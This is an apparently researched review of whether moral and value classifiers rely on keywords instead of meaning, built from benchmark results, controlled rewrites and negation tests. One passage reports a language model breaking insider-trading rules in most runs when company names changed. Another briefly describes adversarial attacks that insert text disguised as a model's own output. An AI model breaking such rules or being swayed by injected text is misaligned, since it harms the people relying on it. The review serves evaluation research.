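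The lists do show some large differences for individual words.

| Word | Moral element | z-score on one topic | z-score on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| fraudulent | Cheating | 22.6 (All Lives Matter) | 16.0 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | Betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | Purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
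| embarrassing | Degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

Differences this large can account for much of the distance between two word lists. If All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter share 3,000 words, "treason" alone makes up about 30% of the squared distance between their lists for betrayal.

Liscio and colleagues also checked the m-distances against people's impressions. Crowd workers saw the ten highest-weighted words for the same element in each of three topics and judged whether topic A was more like B or C. Each of the 1,050 comparisons received three judgements, and 159 of the 186 workers passed the control questions. The rank correlation between the distances and the workers' answers averaged a moderate 0.4, with 0.74 for fairness and −0.05 for purity. Since the workers saw no tweets, their answers can support using the distance to summarize the word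 lists, but they can't show whether the model classifies any text correctly.

### Do similar word lists mean better transfer?

Liscio and colleagues found that models tended to do better on another topic when they relied on words similar to those used by that topic's own model. The correlation between d-distance, which measures how far apart two models' word lists are, and macro-F1 on other topics was −0.79.

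However, the topics in this test were not really new to the models, because each model had trained on the other six topics before a final round on its own. The model that finished on Hurricane Sandy reached an F1 of 0.54 on held-out Sandy tweets, while the model that finished on MeToo reached 0.72 on Sandy tweets. On all seven topics, the best model from another topic scored higher than the topic's own model did on held-out tweets. The outside models had probably trained on many of the tweets they were tested on, so their scores partly measure how much they forgot in the final round.

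The correlation also depends heavily on hate speech and the Baltimore protests, two topics with few moral labels. For example, only four hate-speech tweets are labeled fairness. Models do badly on these topics, and the topics' poor word lists make them look distant from all the others. Without these two topics, the published tables give a rank correlation of only about −0.3. For four of the remaining five topics, models trained on closer topics still tended to do better, so the relationship is probably real but much weaker than −0.79 suggests.

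### What a heavy word leaves open

A high weight on "family" could come from a keyword shortcut or from correct reading, since the word is often good evidence of benevolence. Telling the two apart requires looking at sentences where the word is misleading, such as one about a man who empties the family bank account.

Adding up impacts over a whole collection hides these cases. A word's total is its average impact times the number of times it occurs, so an impact of 0.05 in 400 tweets counts the same as an impact of 0.5 in 40. Positive and negative impacts also cancel. Liscio and colleagues suggest that "embarrassing" has no weight for degradation on Hurricane Sandy because the word isn't relevant there. They may be right, but its total would also be near zero if few of those tweets used it.

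The weight of "brotherhood" looks more suspicious. Brotherhood is closer to loyalty than to purity, and only 81 All Lives Matter tweets are labeled purity, so the model could have learned the link from a handful of them. But some of those tweets might describe brotherhood as sacred, in which case the model would be classifying them correctly.

A somewhat better check is to compare a model's important words with the words people consider important. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) do this for CHARM, a classifier of moral foundations that they built on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Annotators marked the words that justified each label, and CHARM learned to mark such words too. The words marked by both CHARM and the annotators made up about 62% of the words marked by either. Deleting the words CHARM marked lowered the probability it gave the correct label by 0.25 on average, while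 keeping only those words lowered it by 0.02. CHARM therefore seems to use the marked words.

But human annotators mark keywords too. In one example, their evidence for loyalty includes "teamwork" and "her team". A model that looked only for words about teams would agree with them, but it would also wrongly detect loyalty in a sentence about someone who sabotaged her team.

### Value classifiers on religious and newspaper arguments

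Out-of-domain tests provide a second kind of evidence about keyword shortcuts. A word that predicts a value in one source may not predict it in another, so a model that relies on the word should do worse on the new source.

*SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports a test like this for value classifiers. In the competition, ValueEval'23, 39 teams built systems to decide which of twenty value categories an argument draws on. Nineteen of the categories come from Schwartz, and the organisers added objectivity. The systems did not have to predict whether an argument was for or against a value.

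Most of the training arguments came from a collection on controversial topics in the US. The main test set had similar sources, but none of its conclusions appeared in training. Two other test sets came from sources not used in training: 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a tenth-century Islamic text, and 80 from New York Times articles about the pandemic. The table shows macro-F1.

| System | Main test | Religious text | Newspaper |
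|---|---|---|---|
| Team Adam Smith (best on the main test) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Team Hitachi (best on the newspaper) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BERT, the organisers' baseline | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Every value assigned to every argument | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The last row shows that the drops are partly due to class balance. Assigning every value to every argument needs no understanding and involves no keywords, yet its score falls by about half. This system finds every true label, and its precision is p, the average share of arguments that have a given value. Its score is therefore

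F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which puts p at about 15% on the main test, 7% on the religious text and 8% on the newspaper. Labels are simply rarer in the two new sources, which makes false alarms more costly.

If Adam Smith's precision and recall on the main test were both 0.56, it would find 56% of the true labels and wrongly assign about 8% of the labels that don't apply. If those rates stayed the same and only p, the share of true labels, changed, its F1 would be roughly 0.43 on the religious text and 0.46 on the newspaper. Its actual F1 on the religious text was 0.40, so class balance could explain most of that drop. On the newspaper it was only 0.27, so something else must also have lowered the score.

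Keyword shortcuts are one possible cause. "Rights" or "freedom" might point to different values in an article about courts and epidemics than in a general debate. New vocabulary is another, because a model that has learned little about public health orders can misclassify arguments about them without using any shortcut. Different labelling rules are less likely to be the cause, since crowdworkers labelled all the sources under the same scheme. The newspaper set also has only 80 arguments, so an average category has six or seven positive examples, and a few errors can change its F1 a lot.

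### A gap without a new topic

Models can also do badly on new texts from a familiar source. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained BERT on 7,500 examples to identify the moral foundation behind a situation or a rule of thumb. The texts came from the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), which is about chatbot replies, and from Social Chemistry 101, the source of ValueNet's scenarios. On the rules of thumb, accuracy approached 100% on the training examples after several passes through the data but stayed clearly lower on held-out examples. The gap was much smaller on a standard sentiment task.

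Liu and colleagues reduced the moral foundations to two classes and increased the training set from 1,000 examples towards 210,000. Held-out accuracy didn't improve on Social Chemistry and improved only slightly on MIC, but it rose towards 100% on the sentiment task.

Liu and colleagues think this happens because moral labels group together situations described in very different words. For example, authority covers both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". Language models learn meaning largely from which words occur together, so the researchers argue that a model can classify a new situation only if it has trained on a very similar one.

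In a further experiment, they fine-tuned larger models to write rules of thumb and moral judgements. For each test situation, they ranked a sample of training situations by

similarity of internal representations × probability of the training answer

where the second factor is how likely the model is to give the right answer to the training situation. They then checked whether the model was more inclined to give the test situation the answers from the more similar half of the sample. This was true for 91% to 99.8% of test situations. But a competent reader would probably pass this check too, because similar situations usually call for similar judgements. In the sentiment task, where the model generalises well, only about half of the ten closest training examples had the same label as the test example, which is about what chance would give with two labels.

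These results are weak evidence for keyword shortcuts in particular. If "mom" usually goes with authority in the training examples, it usually does in held-out examples from the same dataset too, so a model that relies on the word will do about equally well on both. A large gap between training and held-out scores looks more like memorisation. Noisy labels could also cause the gap. Liu and colleagues argue that the task can't be too difficult because the model fits its training data so well, but a large model can also fit noisy labels by memorising them.

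### Fine-tuned and prompted models on new datasets

A drop on a new dataset is easier to interpret when a model that never trained on the old one is tested on both. In MoVa, Chen and colleagues provide this comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from 2024. Their main prompt has it judge all the moral foundations of a text at once. Fu and Rizoiu later tested CHARM on the same datasets. The table also includes Mformer, an older set of fine-tuned classifiers. CHARM and Mformer trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news, but not on the last four datasets.

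The measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random text with the label above a random text without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't fall just because a label becomes rarer.

| Dataset | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
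| Social Chemistry | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| MIC | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

CHARM's average is only about 0.05 lower on the last four datasets than on the first three, but its F1 falls further, from 0.66 to 0.54. Fu and Rizoiu describe the drops as generally moderate and infer that CHARM doesn't rely only on words specific to its training datasets.

CHARM's score drops only slightly on the new datasets, but the average for the prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, rises by more than 0.08, which suggests that the new datasets are easier. CHARM scores 0.12 higher than GPT-4o-mini on CHARM's training datasets and 0.02 lower on the others, so its whole advantage seems to be specific to the datasets it trained on. Some of the public test sets, especially the vignettes from 2015, may have been in GPT-4o-mini's pretraining data. But even without the vignettes, CHARM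 has no lead on the new datasets, where both models score 0.79.

The lost advantage could have come from keyword shortcuts, but it could also have come from labelling conventions. Trained undergraduates labelled the tweets and Reddit comments, while crowdworkers labelled Social Chemistry and MIC. A fine-tuned model learns how one group of annotators applies the labels, then loses points when another group applies them differently. Chen and colleagues give an example from MIC, a rule that people should be free to choose their relationships. The prompted model labelled it as liberty, but the annotators did not. A model that had learned these annotators' habits would score better on this rule without understanding it any better.

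Fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o-mini fit either explanation. Chen and colleagues found that training it on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on new datasets. Training on 30,000 examples helped, but the original model with the MoVa prompt still had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of dataset and foundation.

A similar pattern appears for Schwartz's values in a set of language model answers to adversarial questions, labeled for polarity as well as relevance. Two fine-tuned models were the most accurate on answers like those they had trained on, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were more accurate on answers to questions from a different source, at 0.87 each. On arguments from different countries, though, the prompted models beat a BERT model trained on US arguments even on the US ones, so its weaker results elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer.

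Fu and Rizoiu also retrained CHARM with one training corpus left out at a time, and transfer looked much worse in these tests. AUC on the missing corpus fell from 0.87 to 0.55 for tweets, from 0.91 to 0.55 for Reddit comments and from 0.83 to 0.52 for news, all barely better than guessing. Leaving out Reddit comments also cut the AUC on tweets from 0.87 to 0.66, even though the tweets were still in the training data. Missing vocabulary can't easily explain that drop, so the retraining itself may have gone wrong.

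Even perfect transfer wouldn't rule out keyword shortcuts, because some keywords work almost everywhere. "Kill" is a good sign of harm in tweets, news and vignettes. One of CHARM's inputs is a dictionary score, which uses the words in each text to rate it for seven kinds of cooperation, such as family and reciprocity. Removing this score cut F1 from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on vignettes, neither of which CHARM had trained on. On Social Chemistry and MIC, removing it lowered F1 but slightly raised AUC. A word list can evidently help a model on new topics, and a model that relied on one could do well on all seven datasets while misreading "She refused to kill the dog". Catching that error requires a controlled edit that keeps the keyword but changes what happens to the dog.

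## Rewrites that separate the keyword from the meaning

A controlled rewrite changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest the same, so a large change in the score probably comes from that feature. Separating a keyword from the meaning takes four kinds of sentence, because a sentence can contain the keyword or not and support the value or not. The table gives invented examples for three words, each matched with one value.

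| Word and value | Keyword | Value served | Value not served |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safety", security | Present | She put the safety rail back on the platform. | She took the safety rail off the platform. |
| | Absent | She put the railing back on the platform. | She took the railing off the platform. |
| "family", benevolence | Present | He shared the food with his family. | He hid the food from his family. |
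| | Absent | He shared the food with his wife and sons. | He hid the food from his wife and sons. |
| "money", power | Present | He lent her money so that she would do as he said. | He lent her money so that she could finish her degree. |
| | Absent | He lent her £5,000 so that she would do as he said. | He lent her £5,000 so that she could finish her degree. |

Within each block, going down a column gives meaning-preserving rewrites, which replace the keyword with other words and should leave the score about the same. Going across a row keeps the keyword but changes what happens, so the score should change in these meaning-changing rewrites. Adding "not" can also change the meaning, but none of these sentences needs it.

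The money sentences also test whether a classifier relies on a different surface cue, how pleasant a sentence sounds. A classifier that relied only on this cue would get all four family sentences right, because sharing food is nicer than hiding it. It would get the money sentences backwards, because lending money to control someone serves power even though it is the less pleasant act.

### Two error rates

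Each kind of rewrite has its own error rate:

false-change rate = meaning-preserving pairs whose score changes / all meaning-preserving pairs

missed-change rate = meaning-changing pairs whose score stays the same / all meaning-changing pairs

A classifier needs both a low false-change rate and a low missed-change rate. One that returns 0 for every text has a false-change rate of 0% but a missed-change rate of 100%.

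Both errors can go unnoticed in ordinary test data. Suppose a rule labels a sentence as serving security whenever it contains "safety", and is tested on 1,000 sentences with the following make-up.

| | Serves security | Doesn't serve security |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" present | 80 | 20 |
| "safety" absent | 20 | 880 |

The rule labels 960 of the 1,000 sentences correctly. Its precision and recall are both 80%, so its F1 is 0.80, which would be a good result for a value classifier. But on a test set with 100 sentences in each of the four cells, arranged in matched pairs, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. Its label changes in every meaning-preserving pair and in none of the meaning-changing pairs, so its error rate is 100% on both types.

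The rule does well on the ordinary collection because only 40 sentences are in the two cells where it fails. A keyword search like the one by Qiu and colleagues would miss nearly all the sentences in the bottom row.

Since trained models rarely follow such an all-or-nothing rule, labels alone can miss the problem. Imagine a classifier that gives the four safety sentences these scores:

| | Value served | Value not served |
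|---|---|---|
| "safety" present | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "safety" absent | 0.6 | 0.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four labels are correct and both error rates are zero. But the word "safety" adds 0.3 to the score whatever happens to the railing, which is half the effect of the change in meaning. The average change in score for each kind of rewrite is therefore worth reporting alongside the error rates.

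### The closest tests of values and morals

A short search turned up no published test with all four cells on a classifier of Schwartz's values or of moral foundations. The evidence in the rest of this discussion is therefore indirect and comes mostly from models that judge right and wrong.

The closest study of Schwartz's values is probably *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, which examines errors without rewriting any texts. It looks closely at 62 texts on which at least half of 20 language models made the same mistake. In the largest group, 23 texts, the models labelled universalism as benevolence, apparently treating concern for everyone as care for particular people. In another 11, they labelled conformity as security, apparently because following the rule kept someone safe. The paper concludes that the errors concern things like scope, authority and outcome rather than isolated words.

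That counts somewhat against keyword shortcuts, but reading the errors afterwards can't show what the models reacted to, because a story in which obeying a rule keeps people safe is likely to contain words about safety too. The study also kept only texts on which two other language models agreed on the main value. This excluded any text where a keyword misled only one of them, which may have removed some keyword errors.

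*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closer to the two-by-two design. It uses pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differ morally, some differ by another norm, such as prudence or etiquette, and some describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Fourteen fairly small language models completed two prompts for each phrase, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in just "is".

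Liga's team wanted to know which internal parts of the models produce the judgement. One method is to look for features, recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. Many features that seemed to detect morality mostly detected the word "morally". Moral pairs stood out from pairs about other norms in 12 of the 14 sets of features when the prompt contained the word, but in only 3 when it didn't.

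A second method looks at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for verdicts on prudence or manners, with or without the word "morally". So the models responded to what the phrases described, but largely through a general distinction between better and worse. They also distinguished between the norms. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models' top answer matched the human annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, although none of the phrases contained any of the answer words.

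In these prompts, "morally" is part of the question, while "safety" in the railing sentences is part of the situation, so the results don't give an error rate for keywords in a text. They are still a reason for caution about a common kind of evidence, because an internal feature that becomes active on texts about security could be detecting only the word.

### Hard test sets from 2020

Researchers were already concerned about surface cues in moral judgement in 2020, when *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues) introduced ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Many examples come in sets where small differences in wording change the meaning. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the elevator and either holds the door with his foot, which fits "polite", or presses the button to close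 it, which fits "rude". Crowd workers wrote both versions, so they probably read more naturally than edits by a program.

ETHICS also has an ordinary test set of 19,968 examples and a Hard Test of 18,604. According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), a later study that trained a classifier on the data, the makers trained two small language models and kept the candidate examples on which the models made the largest errors, a procedure called adversarial filtration. If the small models relied on keywords, the examples they got wrong should include many where the keywords mislead.

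But examples can be hard for other reasons, including wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are mislabeled, and the small models disagree with the label on 200 examples, including those 50. If the hardest 500 examples go into the hard set, it will contain all 50 mislabeled ones. A perfect reader would then score 90% on the hard set and 100% on the rest, a ten-point gap unrelated to keywords. Filtration also targets the weaknesses of two particular models, which other models may not share.

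Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 far outperformed its predecessors, and they concluded that learning common human values isn't the hard problem for AI ethics. Their prompts accounted for part of the improvement, since defining the context of the judgement and including similar examples from the training set both raised the scores. The data had also been public for three years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen some of it in training.

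Some evidence suggests that models use more than memorised wording on ETHICS. Liga and colleagues used their own phrases to find attention heads, then removed those heads while models read 400 ETHICS scenarios. This reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when ten random heads were removed. Heads found with a separate set of phrases would be unlikely to matter this much if the models handled ETHICS mainly by recalling it.

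### Moral Stories

In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) built test sets aimed more directly at keywords. In each of their 12,000 short stories, someone pursues a goal once morally and once immorally. The researchers asked the writers to avoid charged words like "steal" and "praised" in the actions, but some ordinary words still appeared more often in one kind of action than in the other.

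To test whether a classifier relied on such words, the researchers identified the 100 most biased ones and put the stories that used them least in the test set. The test actions contained none of these words, while training stories contained 2.6 on average. In a second split, the test set held the stories with the most similarly worded actions. A third split tested unfamiliar moral norms. The table gives the language model RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether an action was moral.

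| Information given with the action | Unfamiliar norms | No biased words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

RoBERTa loses about five points without the biased words, but only one point when it also sees the norm, situation and intention. Emelin and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on word correlations, but less so when it has more context. That seems right, although the size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison is with a test set that is itself hard and the three columns use different stories.

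The scores without biased words are also fairly encouraging. A rule based only on those 100 words would be right half the time, since none of them appear, while RoBERTa is right 79% of the time. RoBERTa could be using other words that aren't on the list. But this test set covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table, where the keyword is absent, so it can't show what RoBERTa does when a biased word suggests the wrong label.

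The column for similar wording is closer to a test of meaning-changing rewrites. Each story supplies one moral and one immoral action, so a classifier that gives both the same label gets exactly one right. At 80% accuracy, RoBERTa's missed-change rate could be as high as 40%, if every error is in a different story, or as low as zero, if it always gives the two actions different labels but swaps them in a fifth of the stories. Accuracy on single actions can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to report results by pair.

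The last row shows that a high score can come from a shortcut. RoBERTa still reached 98% to 99% when it was given the action and its consequence without the norm, situation or intention. It could do this by detecting a happy ending, because writers tended to give moral actions happy results and immoral actions unhappy ones.

Later models' scores on these collections need careful interpretation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the moral-judgement model Delphi, used actions from Moral Stories and everyday scenarios from ETHICS as training data. A good score from Delphi or a model built on it could partly reflect exposure to the stories during training.

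### Incidental wording and narrative framing

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with meaning-preserving rewrites. It used 2,939 dilemmas from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each dilemma in eleven ways. Four other language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded) then chose among five verdicts, such as "the narrator is at fault" or "no one is at fault". The flip rate is how often an edited dilemma got a different verdict from the original.

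| Family | Edit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| | Remove a background sentence | 7.9% |
| | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Persuasion | Others support the narrator | 9.1% |
| | The narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| | The other person has done this before | 10.6% |
| | The narrator claims to be in the right | 11.0% |
| | Others blame the narrator | 11.6% |
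| | The narrator has done this before | 12.1% |
| Point of view | First person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| | Third person | 27.3% |

The average flip rates are 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion edits and 24.3% for point-of-view edits. The persuasion edits add information that could reasonably affect a verdict, so those flips aren't all errors.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the surface flips largely noise, because the models also disagree with themselves on about 8.3% of unedited dilemmas. But the 8.3% is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict, while the flip rate compares one new run with the most common of those three verdicts. If a model gives an unusual verdict with a small probability q, three runs will disagree about 3q of the time, and one new run will differ from the usual verdict about q of the time. For a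 dilemma on which the model wavers evenly between two verdicts, these rates are 75% and 50%.

Noise of 8.3% would therefore flip only about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts without any edit. For GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, noise would flip at most 2.6%, but 7.3% flipped after surface edits. So surface edits probably change some verdicts, though not many.

Point of view seems to matter much more, but the experiment changed the question as well as the story. The models had to judge whether the poster was "the asshole" in the original posts, but whether the author was in the wrong in the first-person rewrites. These questions differ slightly, since someone can be within their rights and still behave badly. The models are also very sensitive to how instructions are given. On 100 unedited dilemmas, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5% of the verdicts,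 and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Framing, including the question, thus matters more than incidental wording, but it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to the narrator's point of view alone.

The surface edits changed details like the weather or the time of day. None replaced a morally loaded word with a neutral one, such as "stole" with "took without asking". A model could ignore the weather and still depend heavily on "stole", so none of this measures the effect of a keyword.

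One persuasion edit suggests that the models weren't just matching words. A man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. A simple word counter would more likely have counted "don't think I did anything wrong" as a sign of innocence, or reacted to "wrong" wherever it appeared. The models seem to have treated the sentence as part of his behaviour, though it isn't obvious that it should count so heavily against him.

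Verdicts also flipped more often in unclear cases. Across all the edits, verdicts blaming only the other person changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 54% for verdicts blaming no one. A keyword test should therefore use situations with an obvious answer, because otherwise a changed score may only mean that two answers were about equally good.

Small edits can have a far larger effect in other settings. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested language models acting in an insider-trading scenario and varied details that should be morally irrelevant. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0% of runs with some company names and in 88.7% with others. These figures aren't directly comparable to a flip rate, because they come from the two most extreme versions and a flip rate is an average. They also measure what a model does, not how it classifies a text. Still, a low average flip rate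 evidently doesn't rule out a few words having very large effects.

### Why a stable score can be wrong

A classifier could give +0.8 to both "She took the safety rail off the platform" and "She took the railing off the platform". The pair would pass a stability test, although both scores should be negative.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show that training can improve stability without improving judgement. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, to argue about moral dilemmas. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the better ones earned a higher reward. The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral tasks. For comparison, they gave the original model four worked examples in its prompt instead of training it.

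| Measure | Original | After training | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Swapping the order of two options doesn't change the meaning, and training more than halved the false-change rate. The second row is more like a missed-change rate. When the other party to a quarrel tells the story, the narrator changes, so the answer to "is the narrator in the right?" should usually change too. The trained model still approved of both narrators 44% of the time. Its accuracy on fables fell by about three points, a small drop but probably not due to chance.

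With the worked examples, the original model was the most stable of the three, but it also classified 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may use the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. That explanation is speculative, and the study covers one small model with a single training run per set-up. Still, this case shows that stability can increase while accuracy falls.

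A low false-change rate is a good sign in a value classifier only if the missed-change rate is also low and the labels are correct. A developer who optimised only for stability could lower the false-change rate by making the classifier less responsive to everything, including meaning.

### How to write a keyword-free test set

The bottom row of the two-by-two table needs texts that express a value without its usual words. Research on emotion provides a detailed example of how to write them. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) released 480 short texts for testing whether language models detect an emotion or just its name. The core is 192 stories, each meant to evoke one of eight emotions, including rage, grief and admiration, through the situation alone. The stories cover six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal and medical failure, with four stories for each combination of emotion and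 situation.

A clinical psychologist wrote each story without words or phrases that name its emotion. A story about rage, for example, couldn't contain "furious", its synonyms, related forms such as "fury", or phrases like "lost his temper". A second step checked each text against a list of emotion words, and a third used a sentiment dictionary to find loaded adjectives that the list had missed. The psychologist rewrote any text that failed either check.

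Each story also has a neutral twin with the same people, objects and setting. In one rage story, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal forms. In the twin, the fund has grown by 4%, and the brother's signature is on the original account. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long. A further 48 texts vividly describe things like a lathe cutting brass, to check that a model isn't just reacting to rich description.

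Keeman then ran three automatic checks on the finished texts. The sentiment dictionary still distinguished emotional stories from their neutral twins, but it did so using words that described situations, such as "death" and "withdrawal". The list of emotion words matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional stories and 7.1% in the neutral ones, so it gave no evidence that emotion words remained. The third check, a classifier that takes context into account, gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral ones. But it identified the correct emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% on ordinary texts that contain emotion words.

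The drop from 82.5% to 5.2% may well be strong evidence that the classifier depends on keywords, but some errors were unavoidable because the classifier's seven categories don't match the eight emotions in the stories, which include vigilance and admiration. Keeman's checks also don't include asking readers which emotion they see. If people couldn't tell a loathing story from a rage story either, the classifier's errors would be much weaker evidence that it depends on keywords.

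Removing emotion words leaves other surface cues, as does leaving value words out of ValuePilot. A model could learn that "zero balance" is bad news without understanding the betrayal. The set also doesn't deliberately include texts that use an emotion word without the emotion (the top right cell of the two-by-two table), such as a text about the "furious pace" of building work in which nobody is angry.

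The method would be fairly easy to apply to values. For security, a writer could ban "safe", "secure", "protect", "danger" and related words, perhaps starting from the keyword lists that Qiu and colleagues published. One text might describe a woman who tests the brakes before driving her children to school. A second, otherwise identical text might have her test the radio. Several readers would then need to confirm that testing the brakes serves security and testing the radio doesn't. A complete test would also include versions of both texts that contain a security word.

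### Adversarial rewrites

Most of the edits so far follow a fixed procedure, whereas an adversarial rewrite is written by hand or found by search to make the model err. An attacker could start with "She took the railing off the platform" and try additions that don't change what she did, such as "the safety team's platform" or "the platform by the security desk", until the score for security became positive.

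This is a good way to find failures, but its success rate isn't comparable with an ordinary error rate. If each harmless edit has a 7.5% chance of changing the verdict and the chances are independent, ten attempts will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.075)¹⁰ = 0.54

A model with a low flip rate would fail more than half of the attacks. Some of the successful attacks would also be due to random variation. A model that changes its verdict in 3% of repeated runs on the same text would appear to fail 26% of ten-attempt attacks even if the edits had no effect. The attacker should run each successful rewrite again before counting it.

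Some adversarial edits also change the right answer. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. In one attack, a second model invents a historical or cultural background intended to make a wrong act acceptable or an acceptable act wrong. If the background succeeds, a careful reader should change the verdict too. Another attack inserts text disguised as the tested model's own output. A changed verdict is easier to call an error in that case, because the situation hasn't changed.

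### Do the edits keep the meaning?

The same objection applies to ordinary rewrites. An edit meant to preserve the meaning may have changed it, or may read so oddly that the oddness itself affects the model's output. Even the invented examples about money aren't perfect, since the version with "£5,000" instead of "money" also gives the amount he lent.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of their edited dilemmas. Both judged that every edit preserved the core conflict, and they agreed that 94 passed overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but even with no failures in a random sample of 100, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which is large enough to matter beside a flip rate of 7.5%. One checker also found unintended changes in 19 texts, while the other found them in only 8.

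The requirement that rewrites keep the core conflict is also fairly loose. In a dilemma about body image, the editing model removed a "non-essential" sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three of the four models then changed their verdicts, perhaps rightly. The third-person rewrites call the narrator "the main person", which hardly anyone would write. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly alter how responsible or distant someone seems.

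Liga and colleagues used a stricter check. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each pair belonged to or what the study expected. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and at least four saw the intended kind of norm. They set these rules before collecting any ratings, and 227 pairs passed. They also matched the two versions in each pair for length, so the models couldn't use length as a cue.

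For a value classifier, people should rate each sentence for the value itself, and no one should see both versions of a pair, because they may notice the edit and guess the expected answer. Separate ratings also provide a human error rate. If human ratings differ between versions on 5% of the meaning-preserving pairs, a classifier that changes its answer on 6% is doing about as well as the test can measure.

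## Negation tests

Adding "not" is one of the simplest ways to change a sentence's meaning. "The guard protected the visitors" and "The guard did not protect the visitors" are both about security and share a security keyword, but they have opposite polarity. A value classifier that relies mainly on the keyword will give them similar scores.

Research on older language models gave some reason to expect that value classifiers would miss negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) found that automatic metrics for judging generated text were insensitive to negation, because the language models behind them underestimated how much it changes a sentence's meaning.

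### What the score should do

One might naturally guess that negation multiplies the value score by −1. The table lists five invented edits that test this guess, with the security scores an ordinary reader would probably give them.

| Edit | Before | After | Score before | Score after | Before × −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain negation | The guard protected the visitors. | The guard did not protect the visitors. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
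| Double negation | The guard protected the visitors. | The guard did not fail to protect the visitors. | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Failure verb | The guard protected the visitors. | The guard neglected to protect the visitors. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negated harm | The guard endangered the visitors. | The guard did not endanger the visitors. | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Negation in another clause | The guard protected the visitors. | The guard, who did not speak French, protected the visitors. | +1 | +1 | −1 |

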